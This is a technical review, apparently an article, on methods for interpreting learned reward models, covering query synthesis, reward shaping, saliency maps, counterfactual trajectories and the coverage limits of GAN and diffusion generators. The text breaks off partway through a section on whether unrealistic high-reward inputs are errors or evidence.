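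Random policies act in the environment, and a generative model learns from the recordings which starting states are likely and how each action changes the state. For images, a variational autoencoder also compresses each frame into a latent vector. The reward model is an ensemble of four classifiers that estimate the probability that a transition is good, unsafe or neutral. Each category has a fixed reward, and the predicted reward is the average of the three rewards, weighted by the probabilities. This keeps the prediction within fixed limits, so the search can't produce scores in the hundreds as it did for Filan's CoinRun networks.

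To choose what to ask, ReQueST searches for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximizes

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the generative model and $J$ is one of four objectives:

- **High reward:** the sum of the predicted rewards. This should reveal behaviour that the model overrates before an agent learns to exploit it.
- **Low reward:** the same sum with its sign reversed. This adds examples of unsafe behaviour, which ordinary data often lacks.
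- **Uncertainty:** the average disagreement between each classifier and the ensemble's mean prediction.
- **Novelty:** the distance from the trajectories that the user has already labelled.

The uncertainty objective measures disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If two of the four classifiers give a transition a probability of 1 of being good and the other two give it a probability of 1 of being unsafe, the disagreement is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If all four give each of these categories a probability of one half, the disagreement is 0. The predicted reward is the same in both cases, but a label is likely to resolve a disagreement between the classifiers only in the first.

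The number $\lambda$ sets the tradeoff between realism and informativeness. When it is 0, a state need not plausibly follow from the previous one, although for images every state still has to come from the decoder. At the other extreme, written $\lambda = \infty$, the generative model computes each state from the previous one, and the search can change only the starting state and the actions.

#### The three domains

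The first domain is classifying handwritten digits. The training environment contains only the digits 5 to 9, and the test environment only 0 to 4. High and low reward make little sense for this task, so the experiment uses only the uncertainty and novelty objectives.

In the second domain, a point moves around a square and has to reach a goal region while avoiding a trap. It starts near the goal, in the lower left corner, during training, and near the trap, in the upper right corner, during the test. The third domain is Car Racing, a video game with a 64-by-64 colour view from above, in which driving onto new road is good and leaving the road is unsafe. Its training and test conditions are the same. In all three domains, a program with access to the correct answers simulated the user.

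The researchers compared ReQueST with two methods that ask only about behaviour that occurs in the training environment. One method takes this behaviour from a policy that optimizes the current reward model, and the other takes it from random actions. They report that ReQueST's final performance was at least twice as good. In the navigation task, ReQueST's reward model recognized 100% of the unsafe states and its agent never entered the trap, while the other methods recognized none and their agents failed 75% of the time.

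The setup strongly favoured ReQueST. The competing methods almost never encountered the trap during training, so they had little chance to include it in their queries. In the digit task, the generative model had been trained on all ten digits, including five that the competing methods never encountered. When Reddy and colleagues tested the digit and navigation models under the training conditions instead, ReQueST did about as well as the other methods or worse.

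Comparing the selection rules with random draws from the same generative model is a fairer test. The four objectives clearly beat random draws in Car Racing, but for digits and navigation they mainly reduced the number of labels needed. In those two domains, much of ReQueST's advantage seems to have come from drawing on a wider distribution, and less from the rule for choosing inputs within it.

#### Which objectives helped

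The researchers also removed one objective at a time. Removing uncertainty hurt in the digit and navigation tasks. In Car Racing, removing low reward hurt most, because cars in ordinary data rarely leave the road. Novelty helped with digits early on but slowed learning later, because the search kept producing grainy versions of the same few digits. These images were far from the labelled data by the chosen distance measure but looked much the same to a person.

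In the navigation task, the first high-reward queries clustered in the far upper right corner. The example trajectories had passed through neutral states before reaching good ones farther up and to the right, so the reward model had extrapolated that going even farther was better. The simulated user labelled the corner neutral, which corrected the mistake. Later, the high-reward queries gathered inside the goal, the low-reward queries inside the trap, and the uncertain ones around the edges of both. These points alone would give a fairly accurate picture of what the reward model had learned.

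The best value of $\lambda$ also varied by task. An intermediate value worked best for digits, full realism for Car Racing, and 0 for the navigation task, which the researchers had designed to produce that result. In Car Racing, the search initially produced incomprehensible trajectories even with a high $\lambda$. The trajectories made sense only after the researchers started each one from a real frame and changed how the search represented later frames.

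#### From training to explaining

Reddy and colleagues suggest that the queries could also help people inspect the reward model. Users could stop labelling once the high-reward trajectories look good, the low-reward ones look bad, and the uncertain ones are hard for a person to judge too. This is sensible, but they used simulated users, so they could not test whether it works for people.

A good training query also isn't always a good explanation. The label for an uncertain input may improve the reward model a lot, but the input shows a person only that the classifiers disagree. If the finished reward model is a single network, measuring disagreement requires training several more.

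The networks can also make the same mistake. Both of Filan's CoinRun networks gave almost no reward for reaching a coin above the agent, so a rule that selects inputs where their outputs differ would probably have missed those frames.

### How shaping defeats the highest-reward rule

ReQueST's user labels every transition separately, which leaves little room for reward shaping. A reward model trained on comparisons of longer stretches can divide the reward among the steps in more ways, so the highest-reward rule can be misleading even when nothing is wrong with the model.

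For example, a path might have two steps, from a start state to a middle state and then to a goal worth 10. The reward also includes a shaping term with a potential of 20 at the middle state and 0 at the other two, and there is no discounting.

| Step | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 20 − 0 = 20 | 20 |
| Middle to goal | 10 | 0 − 20 = −20 | −10 |
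| Total | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The total is still 10, and every policy ranks where it did before. An agent that stepped in and out of the middle state would gain 20 and lose 20 each time, for no net reward. But the highest-scoring transition is now the one into the middle state, and the lowest-scoring is the one that reaches the goal. A researcher who relied on these two transitions would wrongly conclude that the model rewards loitering halfway and punishes reaching the goal.

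Random draws don't solve this problem, since they would include the same confusing scores. The uncertainty rule can fail too. If the training data compares only whole episodes that start in the same state, several networks with different shaping terms could fit it equally well. Their scores for single steps would differ greatly, even though the same policy would be best under all of them.

One solution is to select whole episodes by total reward, in which the shaping terms cancel, but this loses the detail of single transitions. Another is to remove the shaping before selecting inputs.

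### Simplifying the reward before showing it

Jenner and Gleave chose the second solution. Their preprocessing method adds a new shaping term to the learned reward and adjusts its potential $\Phi$ until the result, $R'$, is as easy to read as possible:

$$\min_\Phi \; J(R')$$

Here $J$ measures how hard the reward is to read. The method needs only the reward model's outputs, not its weights.

They tried two kinds of measure. The sparsity measure averages $|R'|$ or $\log(1+|R'|)$ over transitions, so it favours rewards that are 0 almost everywhere. The smoothness measure does the same with the difference between consecutive rewards, so it favours rewards that change gradually over time. Neither measure covers every readable reward, so they suggest producing several simplified versions and letting the user choose.

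The two-step path shows what the measures do. The table adds a possible move from the middle state back to the start and lists the rewards for different potentials remaining on the middle state.

| Remaining potential | Start to middle | Middle to goal | Middle back to start | Total size, first two moves | Total size, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | −10 | −20 | 30 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | 10 | 20 |
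| 5 | 5 | 5 | −5 | 10 | 15 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With only the two steps of the path, the last three rows tie under the plain sparsity measure. The logarithmic version rules out the even split but still doesn't determine which step should get the 10. Adding the backward move identifies the original reward, because only the original leaves that move at 0. Minimizing the smoothness measure on the path alone would give the even split of 5 and 5, which is a valid way to write the same reward but no longer singles out reaching the goal. So even an exact method can recover the intended reward only if it includes enough of the transitions around the path.

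#### Results and limits

In a 10-by-10 gridworld, Jenner and Gleave added three kinds of shaping, including random potentials, to a reward of 1 for a single goal square. Preprocessing recovered something close to the original reward each time. It also worked for a reward that favours a particular diagonal path, a harder case because that reward isn't sparse.

Learned rewards were harder to interpret. After preprocessing, a gridworld reward learned from comparisons still looked very noisy, though the goal was somewhat easier to see. A reward learned by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning was even further from the true one. Results were better for the hill-climbing car, especially when the simulated human preferences included shaping. Sparsity worked better than smoothness there.

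For the car, preprocessing turned simple shaped versions of the true reward into clean curves, so Jenner and Gleave conclude that the noise left in the learned reward was probably real error. A researcher can therefore use preprocessing to separate harmless oddities from ones that need an explanation. An oddity that remains may still do little harm, since a policy can perform well on a somewhat noisy reward.

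Shaping can make the best policy easier or harder to find, and preprocessing can hide this effect, so a policy trained on the original reward may fail even though the simplified version looks fine. Preprocessing can also remove too little. If the rules of the environment will never change, a researcher could safely treat many more rewards as equivalent, such as those that divide reward differently between the possible outcomes of an action but keep the same average. Jenner and Gleave also judged readability from their own plots, without testing whether other people understood the simplified rewards better.

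### Saliency maps and hand-made pairs

Michaud and colleagues used pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, which they chose with the help of saliency maps. In their gridworld, the correct reward depends on both frames, because the first shows where the goal block is and the second shows whether the agent has covered it. The saliency maps showed that the learned reward was far more sensitive to the second frame, so the reward model couldn't be computing the reward in the intended way.

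This led the team to guess that the model rewards the absence of visible goal blocks, which they confirmed by deleting the block and by adding a second one. Adding many blocks produced a large negative reward, which slightly revises the guess, since the model evidently subtracts reward for visible blocks instead of only checking for their absence.

They describe saliency maps as a way to generate hypotheses and edited inputs as a slower way to test them. Either alone would have been weaker, because the map showed which frame mattered but not how, and few people would think to delete the goal without a reason. They also tried more elaborate attribution methods, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, but found that these worked poorly in this setting.

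#### The score display in Seaquest

For Atari games, the team trained reward models on expert play and measured how much the predicted reward changed when they blurred each part of the frame. Blurring the ball had the largest effect in Breakout, as one would expect, but in Seaquest, a submarine game, blurring the score display did.

The difference arises because Seaquest updates the displayed score at the same step as the reward, so a network only has to detect that the digits have changed. Breakout updates it one step later, too late to be useful. Removing the score from the frames left the Breakout model's outputs unchanged but made the Seaquest model's very noisy, which is consistent with the maps.

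They then trained policies on these reward models, which had all learned from frames that included the score. The table gives each policy's return under the true reward.

| Game | Policy trained on the true reward | Policy trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 |

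The policy trained on the learned Seaquest reward earned 41% as much as the one trained on the true reward when the score was shown, and 58% as much when it was removed. So removing the score, the feature the reward model relied on most, did not widen the gap. The comparison is rough because removing the score also nearly halved the return of the policy trained on the true reward, but it is no evidence that the noisy outputs were disastrous.

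Michaud and colleagues conclude that the usual methods draw attention to many changes in reward that don't matter. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes all the outputs greatly but leaves the best policy the same. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may barely change the outputs but can completely change the policy. A saliency map or an edited pair measures the size of the change in output, so it gives the scaling far more weight than the swap. Michaud and colleagues suggest measures such as EPIC, which ignore scaling and shaping, as a starting point for better methods.

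### Counterfactual trajectories

Making pairs by hand takes time and depends on someone having the right idea. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) automates this for sequences of behaviour. Each explanation consists of two short trajectories that start in the same state, with the average reward of each. In the paper's illustration, a car that drives straight gets a reward of 4 and a car that swerves gets 2, which suggests the model penalizes swerving or getting close to the other lane.

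The inputs are pairs of whole trajectories, because changing a single state could produce a situation that no series of actions leads to. The first is part of an episode by a policy trained on the reward model. The second is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the agent had acted differently from that point on.

#### The six criteria

Wehner and colleagues adapted six criteria for a good counterfactual from research on explanations:

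| Criterion | What a good pair has | How they measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A clear difference in reward | Absolute difference between the two average rewards |
| Proximity | Similar behaviour | Distance between the closest matching steps, based on positions and actions |
| Diversity | Something earlier pairs did not show | Differences in length, starting time and direction of the reward change |
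| State importance | A start where the choice of action matters | How strongly the policy favours some actions over others |
| Realism | A counterfactual that a trained policy might produce | The counterfactual's average reward minus the original's |
| Sparsity | Little to compare | Combined length of the two trajectories |

Two of these measures are questionable. The printed formula for state importance is the entropy of the policy's action distribution, $-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$, which is largest where the action probabilities are closest to equal. The text describes the opposite, so either the formula or the description probably has the wrong sign. The realism measure assumes that a trained policy is likely to produce whatever scores highly. This makes sense for predicting what the policy will do, but it also counts a bizarre exploit as realistic if the reward model scores it highly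 enough.

Validity also conflicted with both sparsity and proximity, because pairs with a large difference in reward tended to be longer and less similar. The method rescales each criterion from 0 to 1 and adds them with adjustable weights.

#### Generating the pairs

The main algorithm is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to explore possible moves. It builds a counterfactual from each state of the original episode, one action at a time. It runs ten rounds of exploration to choose each action. Each round picks a promising branch, extends it by an action, continues with random actions until the trajectory ends, and scores the resulting pair on the six criteria. The algorithm then takes the action with the best estimated score. After trying every starting state, it returns the best pair overall.

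A simpler algorithm makes the agent deviate from the original for three steps and then lets the policy continue. The baseline picks a random starting point and random actions.

| | Tree search | Deviate and continue | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average combined score | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Seconds per pair | 14.86 | 5.46 | 0.04 |
| Average length in steps | 2.8 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

At these speeds, 1,000 pairs take about four hours with tree search and 40 seconds with the random method.

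#### The test with a proxy human

The test environment is a gridworld of a burning building. The agent earns 10 points for each of seven people it rescues and 1 point for each step it spends using a fire extinguisher. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning produced a reward model from 1,000 demonstrations, and the algorithms then generated pairs to explain it.

Wehner and colleagues used a small neural network in place of people. Its inputs were 46 hand-designed features of each trajectory, such as the number of people rescued and the average distance to the extinguisher. They trained it on 800 pairs to predict the average reward of each trajectory in a pair and the difference between the two. They then measured how well its predictions correlated with the reward model's outputs on new pairs.

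The network learned most from the tree-search pairs, significantly less from the simpler algorithm's pairs, and much less from random ones. But the correlation between its predictions and the reward was at most 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most about 36% of the variation in reward. The researchers suggest that the features may have lost information, 800 pairs may be too few, or the reward model may have been noisy.

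To find out which criteria mattered, they generated pairs using 30 different weightings of the criteria. Putting more weight on validity helped the network most. Putting more weight on sparsity barely helped or even hurt. The best weighting did give sparsity a high weight, but they think this may be luck.

These results depend on the learner. When a linear model replaced the network, the correlations fell to between 0.1 and 0.4, the simpler algorithm beat tree search, and realism became the most important criterion for the tree-search pairs. Since the ranking changed with the learner, there is little reason to expect either ranking to hold for people. A person would also never read 800 pairs, and would probably value short ones more than a network does, as Wehner and colleagues point out. They tested only one reward model in one environment.

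Shaping also affects these pairs. The two trajectories start in the same state, so that state's potential cancels, but they usually end in different states. Without discounting, if the potentials of the final states differ by 20 and each trajectory has three steps, shaping alone changes the difference in average reward by almost 7. The validity criterion would then favour pairs that give no information about which policy is best. Running both trajectories to the end of the episode would avoid this but make them much longer. Simplifying the reward first, as Jenner and Gleave do, might be better.

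A generator could produce pairs of single transitions in a similar way. Starting from a latent vector $z$, the search would look for a nearby vector $z'$ that changes the reward as much as possible:

$$\max_{z'} \; \big|R(G(z')) - R(G(z))\big| - \mu \lVert z' - z \rVert^2$$

The number $\mu$ sets how strongly the search keeps the two close together. The method would need no hypothesis in advance and no game that can return to an earlier state. But a small change in $z$ can alter the coin, the agent and the background all at once, so the researcher would still have to edit the frames to find out which change mattered. (For text, a language model can rewrite one aspect of a response and leave the rest alone.)

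### Tests on people

No published study seems to have shown people inputs chosen by different rules and measured which rule best helped them understand a learned reward model, though some recent studies come close.

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants had to choose the reward functions that would lead to better policies. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw a score for how well each function's ranking of trajectories matched a person's ranking, and 95% when a visual display was added to the score. One participant said the trajectories contained all the necessary information but would be very hard to go through on paper. This suggests that a good summary can help more than additional examples. However, someone has to rank trajectories before the score can be calculated, so it checks a reward against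 known preferences and may not reveal an unexpected fault.

Two studies from 2026 compare ways of choosing what to show people when training a reward model, as in ReQueST, rather than interpreting one. In *CRED* (2026), participants chose between the two robot trajectories in each pair, and three methods were used to select the pairs. The study measured how closely the learned reward matched the true one, how demanding the task was, and how easy the pairs were to compare. The last two measures also matter for interpretation, since a pair that is very informative in theory is of little use if people can't tell the two trajectories apart.

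*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) varied how the system selected its questions and whether it explained their purpose. Participants answered ten questions for each of two tasks and rated how well they understood why the system was asking. The study used simulated trajectories because a real robot would need a safety filter that allowed only acceptable behaviour. According to the study, reward models trained on such filtered data give too much reward to behaviour that people reject. Explaining a reward model using only examples of good behaviour raises the same concern.

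A better way to measure understanding is to have people predict behavior they haven't seen. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), participants learned how a robot behaves in small gridworlds and then had to predict its actions in new ones. For a reward model, participants could study 20 inputs chosen by one rule, then predict the rewards of new inputs drawn at random from the coverage distribution. This would be the human version of Wehner and colleagues' test. Using the same new inputs for every rule would make the comparison between rules fair.

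## What a generator leaves out and what it adds

Every selection rule is limited to inputs that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces an input showing an agent touching a coin, neither random sampling nor a search for high rewards will find one, whatever score the reward model would have given it. A generator can also produce inputs showing things that never occur in the game.

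Fidelity, coverage and consistency are separate properties of a generator. Fidelity means that its samples look real. Coverage means that they include every kind of real input. Consistency applies to transitions, and means that the second frame could follow the first after the stated action. A generator that always returned the same recorded transition would have perfect fidelity and consistency but almost no coverage. One that paired recorded frames at random would produce realistic frames of every kind, but almost none of its pairs would be consistent.

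### Measuring fidelity and coverage

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) introduced separate scores for fidelity and coverage, because a single number cannot distinguish the ways a generator fails. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) gave a simpler version in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*. They pass 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images through an image classifier and use the activations of a late layer as each image's feature vector. They then draw a ball around each vector that reaches its third-nearest neighbour in the same set. The balls around real images approximate the region of realistic images, and the balls around generated images approximate the region the generator can reach. Precision, which measures fidelity, is the share of generated images that fall in the realistic region. Recall, which measures coverage,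 is the share of real images that fall in the region the generator can reach.

The more common score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the features of real ($r$) and generated ($g$) images:

$$\lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better, but the FID alone does not show what is wrong with the images. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared several setups of StyleGAN, a GAN that generates faces. Two had nearly the same FID, although one produced good faces with limited variety and the other produced varied faces that were almost all broken. BigGAN, which generates many kinds of object, had a good FID for lemons and broccoli but very low recall, meaning that it missed most of the variation in the real pictures. Real pictures of lemons vary little, so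 this barely changes the FID.

A generator can likewise omit a rare event with almost no effect on its FID. Suppose a single feature is 1 higher when the agent touches a coin, as it does in 0.93% of Filan's CoinRun transitions, and otherwise varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. A generator that omits every coin and gets everything else right would have a Fréchet distance of about 0.00017 from the real data, the same as if it had shifted the feature by 0.013 in every sample. Nobody would notice a difference that small, since Kynkäänniemi and colleagues observed FID changes of up to 14% between successive snapshots of one StyleGAN training run.

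Omitting every coin lowers overall recall by less than one percentage point, so the researcher has to compute recall on the rewarded transitions alone, where it should fall to 0. It may stay higher because of the features used to compute it. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose the features that gave the best results, presumably by placing less emphasis on exact spatial arrangement, but in CoinRun that arrangement distinguishes touching a coin from standing one step short of it. Features that record the positions of objects would suit a game better.

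Outliers can also inflate recall. Suppose each ball reached only the nearest neighbour and the generated features were 0, 1 and 10. The ball around 10 would have a radius of 9, so that one outlier would make every real input between 1 and 19 count as covered. *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models* (Sykes, Simon and Rabin, 2024) places most versions of these measures in a common framework and identifies the sources of their known faults.

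Neither score measures consistency if the researcher computes it on single frames. Joining the features of both frames and the action helps, as long as the features are sensitive to small movements.

Precision also trades off against recall. Truncation, which pulls latent vectors towards their average, makes StyleGAN's faces better but more alike. At full truncation, precision is high and recall is zero. The penalty on the length of $z$ in latent search has a similar effect, so raising it to get cleaner frames probably reduces coverage.

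### Mode dropping

Mode dropping is a generator's failure to produce some kinds of input that occur in its training data. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for it by running 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images through a network that assigns each pixel to one of 336 object classes, then comparing the area each class covered. A GAN trained on photographs of churches generated too few people, cars and fences.

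The generator left the missing objects out entirely rather than drawing them blurred or misshapen. It drew a plausible scene without them, so someone looking through its samples would see nothing wrong. Rarity does not fully explain the omissions, since the church GAN neglected people even though they are more common in the photographs than fountains. Bau and colleagues leave the reason open. Some shapes may be hard to learn even when examples are plentiful.

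They also compared three GANs trained on the same bedroom photographs, using the FID formula with object areas as the features. The distance from real bedrooms was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two random samples of real bedrooms differed by 5.57, so sampling noise accounts for only a small part of these distances. WGAN-GP generated too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN got those right but still generated too few doors, wardrobes and people.

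#### When the missing event is the rewarded one

A GAN's objective only slightly penalizes the generator for leaving out an event that makes up under 1% of the data. With the best possible discriminator, the original GAN objective is −1.386 when the generator reproduces the data exactly. If the generator leaves out every CoinRun coin but gets everything else right, the objective rises only to −1.380. A batch of 128 transitions also has about a 30% chance of containing no coin. Later GANs use other objectives, but a rare event contributes little to any average over the data.

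A researcher who didn't know about the omission could wrongly conclude that the reward model had learned nothing about coins, because the highest-scoring samples would be ordinary or garbled frames. Small details can also disappear, as the Pong ball did with the ordinary autoencoder in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

Adding more rewarded transitions to the training data should help, although the missing people in the church images show that frequency is not the only factor in what a generator leaves out. Another option is to give the generator a label for whether the transition has a reward. It then has to draw a rewarded transition when the label calls for one, but it can still leave out unusual ones, such as a coin reached from below.

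Measures of mode dropping can also mislead. *CADMA* (2026) tested its diagnostic for dropping by starting with seven modes and gradually moving the generated samples from six of them into the seventh. The diagnostic rose at first, then fell at the last stage, because by definition it responds to regions with too few samples but not to empty ones. A low value can therefore mean either that nothing is missing or that a whole kind of input is gone. Only the overall coverage, which should fall from 1 to 1/7 in this test, distinguishes these cases.

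### Artefacts and supplied detail

*Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019) uses the term "mode invention" for the opposite fault, in which a generator covers all the real data but also produces things that aren't in it. Some of these are obvious, like a garbled platform. Others may change the reward even though they are too faint for a person to notice.

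In the linear reward model discussed earlier, changing every pixel value by 0.02 in the best direction raised the reward by 4.9, while a change of the same size in a random direction typically moved it by 0.03. Suppose the generator makes errors of this size that can vary in 100 independent, randomly oriented directions as $z$ changes. A search that picks the best combination would gain about 0.3, which is ten times the effect of a random error but far less than the 4.9 an optimizer gains by controlling every pixel. Real reward models can react more strongly, as Filan's did to static.

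An artefact does the most damage when it resembles a cue that the reward model uses. Michaud and colleagues found that their Seaquest model relied on changes in the displayed score. Small digits are hard to draw, and if a generator smeared them differently in the two frames, the model might predict a reward although nothing had happened in the game. A person would probably ignore the smudge. Networks can also make such mistakes without a generator. *Understanding RL Vision* describes situations in which a CoinRun agent's network "hallucinated" a feature that was not present.

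Researchers can sometimes remove an artefact by switching off the GAN units that produce it. *GAN dissection*, a study of what individual units in a GAN do, did this for visible artefacts in generated images. Researchers studying a reward model could do the same and then score the transition again. A large change in reward, with the scene otherwise the same, would suggest that the artefact had affected the original score.

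Realistic detail causes a different problem by misleading the observer rather than the reward model. When Bau and colleagues had a bedroom GAN reconstruct a photograph of a dining table with a white tablecloth, it drew something like a bed with a white sheet, because it had learned that a large white rectangle in a room is usually a bed. A generator trained on CoinRun could similarly draw the wall at the end of the level whenever it draws a coin, since the two usually occur together. An observer might then conclude that walls raise the reward. Editing out the wall and scoring the frames again would show whether they do.

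In the Atari study, the agent failed to learn a meaningful policy for Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for its rare rewards, but the search still produced reasonable-looking frames. Their realism came from the generator, so it was not evidence that the agent had learned anything.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models have replaced GANs for much image generation, but according to the review in *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026), both tend to under-represent unusual inputs. *Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes this in diffusion models to a training loss that favours common kinds of image. The paper also reports that classifiers built from diffusion models do markedly worse on images from minority groups.

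The number of distinct kinds of input also matters. *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models* (2025) trained diffusion models on two-dimensional data with between 9 and 900 clusters. Without labels, the models fit the data worse as the number of clusters grew. Giving them a label for each cluster kept the fit good even at 900, and labels inferred by a clustering method also worked fairly well. This supports labelling rewarded transitions, although points on a plane are much simpler than game frames.

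Guidance can narrow coverage further. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect of a label or prompt $c$ by pushing each denoising step away from what the model would do without it. As *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) explains, this approximately samples from

$$p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^\beta$$

and suppresses the less common kinds of image that fit the prompt. Suppose $c$ means "the agent reaches a coin", and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 for the usual side-by-side contact but 0.5 for an agent jumping up to a coin. When $\beta$ is 1, guidance favours the usual contact by a factor of 1.8, on top of its being more common. When $\beta$ is 5, the factor is about 19. Guidance by a reward model has the same form, with $e^{\beta R(x)}$ in place of $p(c \mid x)^\beta$, so it should also concentrate on a few kinds of high-scoring input.

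In a two-dimensional example in *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025), guidance removed outliers but also drew the samples towards the centre of the data. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that strong guidance early in denoising reduces variety in the whole scene, and strong guidance late reduces variety in the details. In one set of city scenes, late guidance made the flying cars nearly identical. In a game, such details could include the ball or the coin.

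This loss of coverage isn't inevitable. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a steering method that beat two others on both accuracy and recall for a standard set of small images, with recall 22% higher than that of a gradient-based method. The comparison was between guided methods, so it doesn't show how much coverage any of them lost relative to unguided sampling.

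Diffusion models also add things that were not in their training data. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained one on images that each contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. Some of its samples had two copies of the same shape. Another model, trained on 5,000 photographs of hands, drew extra fingers. The researchers attribute these errors to the model learning a smooth version of a function that has sharp jumps between separate kinds of data, so some samples fall between those kinds. In a simple test with clusters at 1, 2 and 3, a small share of samples fell between neighbouring clusters. Moving the last cluster from 3 to 4 reduced the number that fell between it and its neighbour, and more training data reduced the number overall.

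A sparse reward jumps in this way. A generator might partly blend an image of an agent one step from the coin with an image of an agent touching it. The blended picture would have no correct reward, so we would learn little about the reward model from a high score.

Aithal and colleagues detect these samples by measuring how much the model's prediction of the finished image fluctuates during the last denoising steps. On synthetic data, their filter removed over 95% of the invented samples and kept 96% of the valid ones. The lost 4% could still matter here. At that rate, the filter would discard about 400 of 10,000 valid CoinRun samples, more than four times the number that show a coin being reached. If the model's predictions also fluctuate a lot for samples of rare events, the filter could remove most of those samples.

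### Testing a generator

Five tests can help separate the generator's faults from the reward model's. No published work seems to apply any of them to a generator for a reward model, although there are precedents for other networks.

| Test | What a failure suggests | Closest published work |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct held-out real transitions | The generator cannot draw something in them | Done for image GANs by Bau and colleagues, and for Atari agents |
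| Compare rewards on real and generated samples | Missing high scores suggest dropped events, and extra ones suggest artefacts | Only reasoned for rewards; Bau and colleagues compared object areas |
| Repeat the search with a second generator | The finding depends on the first generator | Only reasoned |
| Repeat it with randomized reward weights | The finding does not depend on what the reward model learned | Done for saliency maps |
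| Recreate the transition in a simulator | The frames are inconsistent, or the state is unreachable | Related work on paths through mazes |

**Reconstruction.** The obvious way to reconstruct a real input is to search for the $z$ whose output is closest to it. This failed for the 15-layer Progressive GAN even on images that the GAN itself had made, so a poor reconstruction could mean that the search had failed rather than that the generator lacked something. Bau and colleagues therefore adjusted the activations partway through the generator instead. The later layers can produce everything that the whole generator can, and more, so the generator cannot produce anything that they cannot. This method reconstructed the GAN's own images almost perfectly, but large human figures disappeared when it was used on photographs of churches. The test can miss some of what the generator leaves out, because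 the later layers may reproduce things that the full generator cannot.

For a reward model, the held-out set should include plenty of rewarded transitions and some edited ones, such as Filan's jumping frames. If a reconstruction looks right but its reward is wrong, the generator has lost or added something that people overlook.

A generator may never produce an input when sampled, even if it is able to represent it. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) added copies of particular images to the training data of diffusion models. Images with up to four copies appeared at most 0.25 times per 100,000 samples, while every image with at least 16 copies appeared. Comparing the model with one trained without a given image could reveal that image's influence even if it never appeared in the samples. The experiment tested exact copies rather than kinds of scene, but it is a reason to test reconstruction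 and sampling separately.

Comparing histograms of the reward model's scores on real and generated transitions can reveal some of what the generator leaves out or adds. In 10,000 real CoinRun transitions, about 93 should score near 10. If only 40 of 10,000 generated ones do, the gap is nearly four times what chance would usually produce. A cluster of generated scores around 5, or well above 10, would suggest half-merged frames or artefacts. A match between the histograms is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because an artefact can also score 10, and if the reward model fails to recognize a certain kind of coin, transitions score near 0 whether or not the generator draws that coin.

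If only one of two generators produces a surprising high-reward transition, either that generator invented it or the other left it out. Trying to reconstruct the transition with the other generator and searching the recordings for similar frames can help determine which happened. Agreement between the generators doesn't prove they are right, because both learn from the same recordings and can share a weakness. For example, Progressive GAN and StyleGAN both generated too few people in bedroom images.

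As a control, the researcher can replace the reward model's weights with random ones and repeat the latent search. The Atari study notes earlier findings that saliency maps can look believable even for networks with random weights. If latent search on a random reward model also returns tidy pictures of agents beside coins, such pictures are no evidence that the trained model rewards coins. A stricter control is to train a reward model on the same images with their rewards shuffled, which removes any real link between the two.

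With a simulator, the researcher can set up the first generated frame in the game, take the stated action, and compare the result with the second frame. A mismatch shows that the transition is inconsistent. If the frames match, the researcher can search for a sequence of actions that leads to the starting state, though failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning* (2025) shows why this check is needed when a researcher pushes a generator towards rare cases. A diffusion model that planned routes through a maze missed some valid ones. Guiding it towards unusual samples uncovered more of them, but also produced routes that no agent could follow. Pulling the routes back towards the recorded data reduced this problem. Impossible jumps in a platform game may be harder to spot than maze routes that pass through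 walls, because they can look normal.

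## Whether unrealistic high-reward inputs are errors or evidence

People disagree about what it means when a reward model gives a very high score to a generated transition that a simulator cannot reproduce. A researcher can discard the transition as the generator's mistake, but the reward model still gave it that score. Filan's CoinRun networks gave large rewards to static, which raises the same problem.

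The different-path argument concludes that such inputs mislead:

1. An explanation of a reward model should show how it scores the inputs it normally meets.
2. A network may process an off-manifold input very differently from a realistic one, even if both score highly.
3. In that case, the off-manifold input shows little about what raises the scores of realistic inputs.

The exploit argument concludes that they reveal real defects:

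1. People train a reward model so that an optimizer can maximize its score.
2. An optimizer moves towards high scores, whether or not the inputs that earn them resemble the training data.
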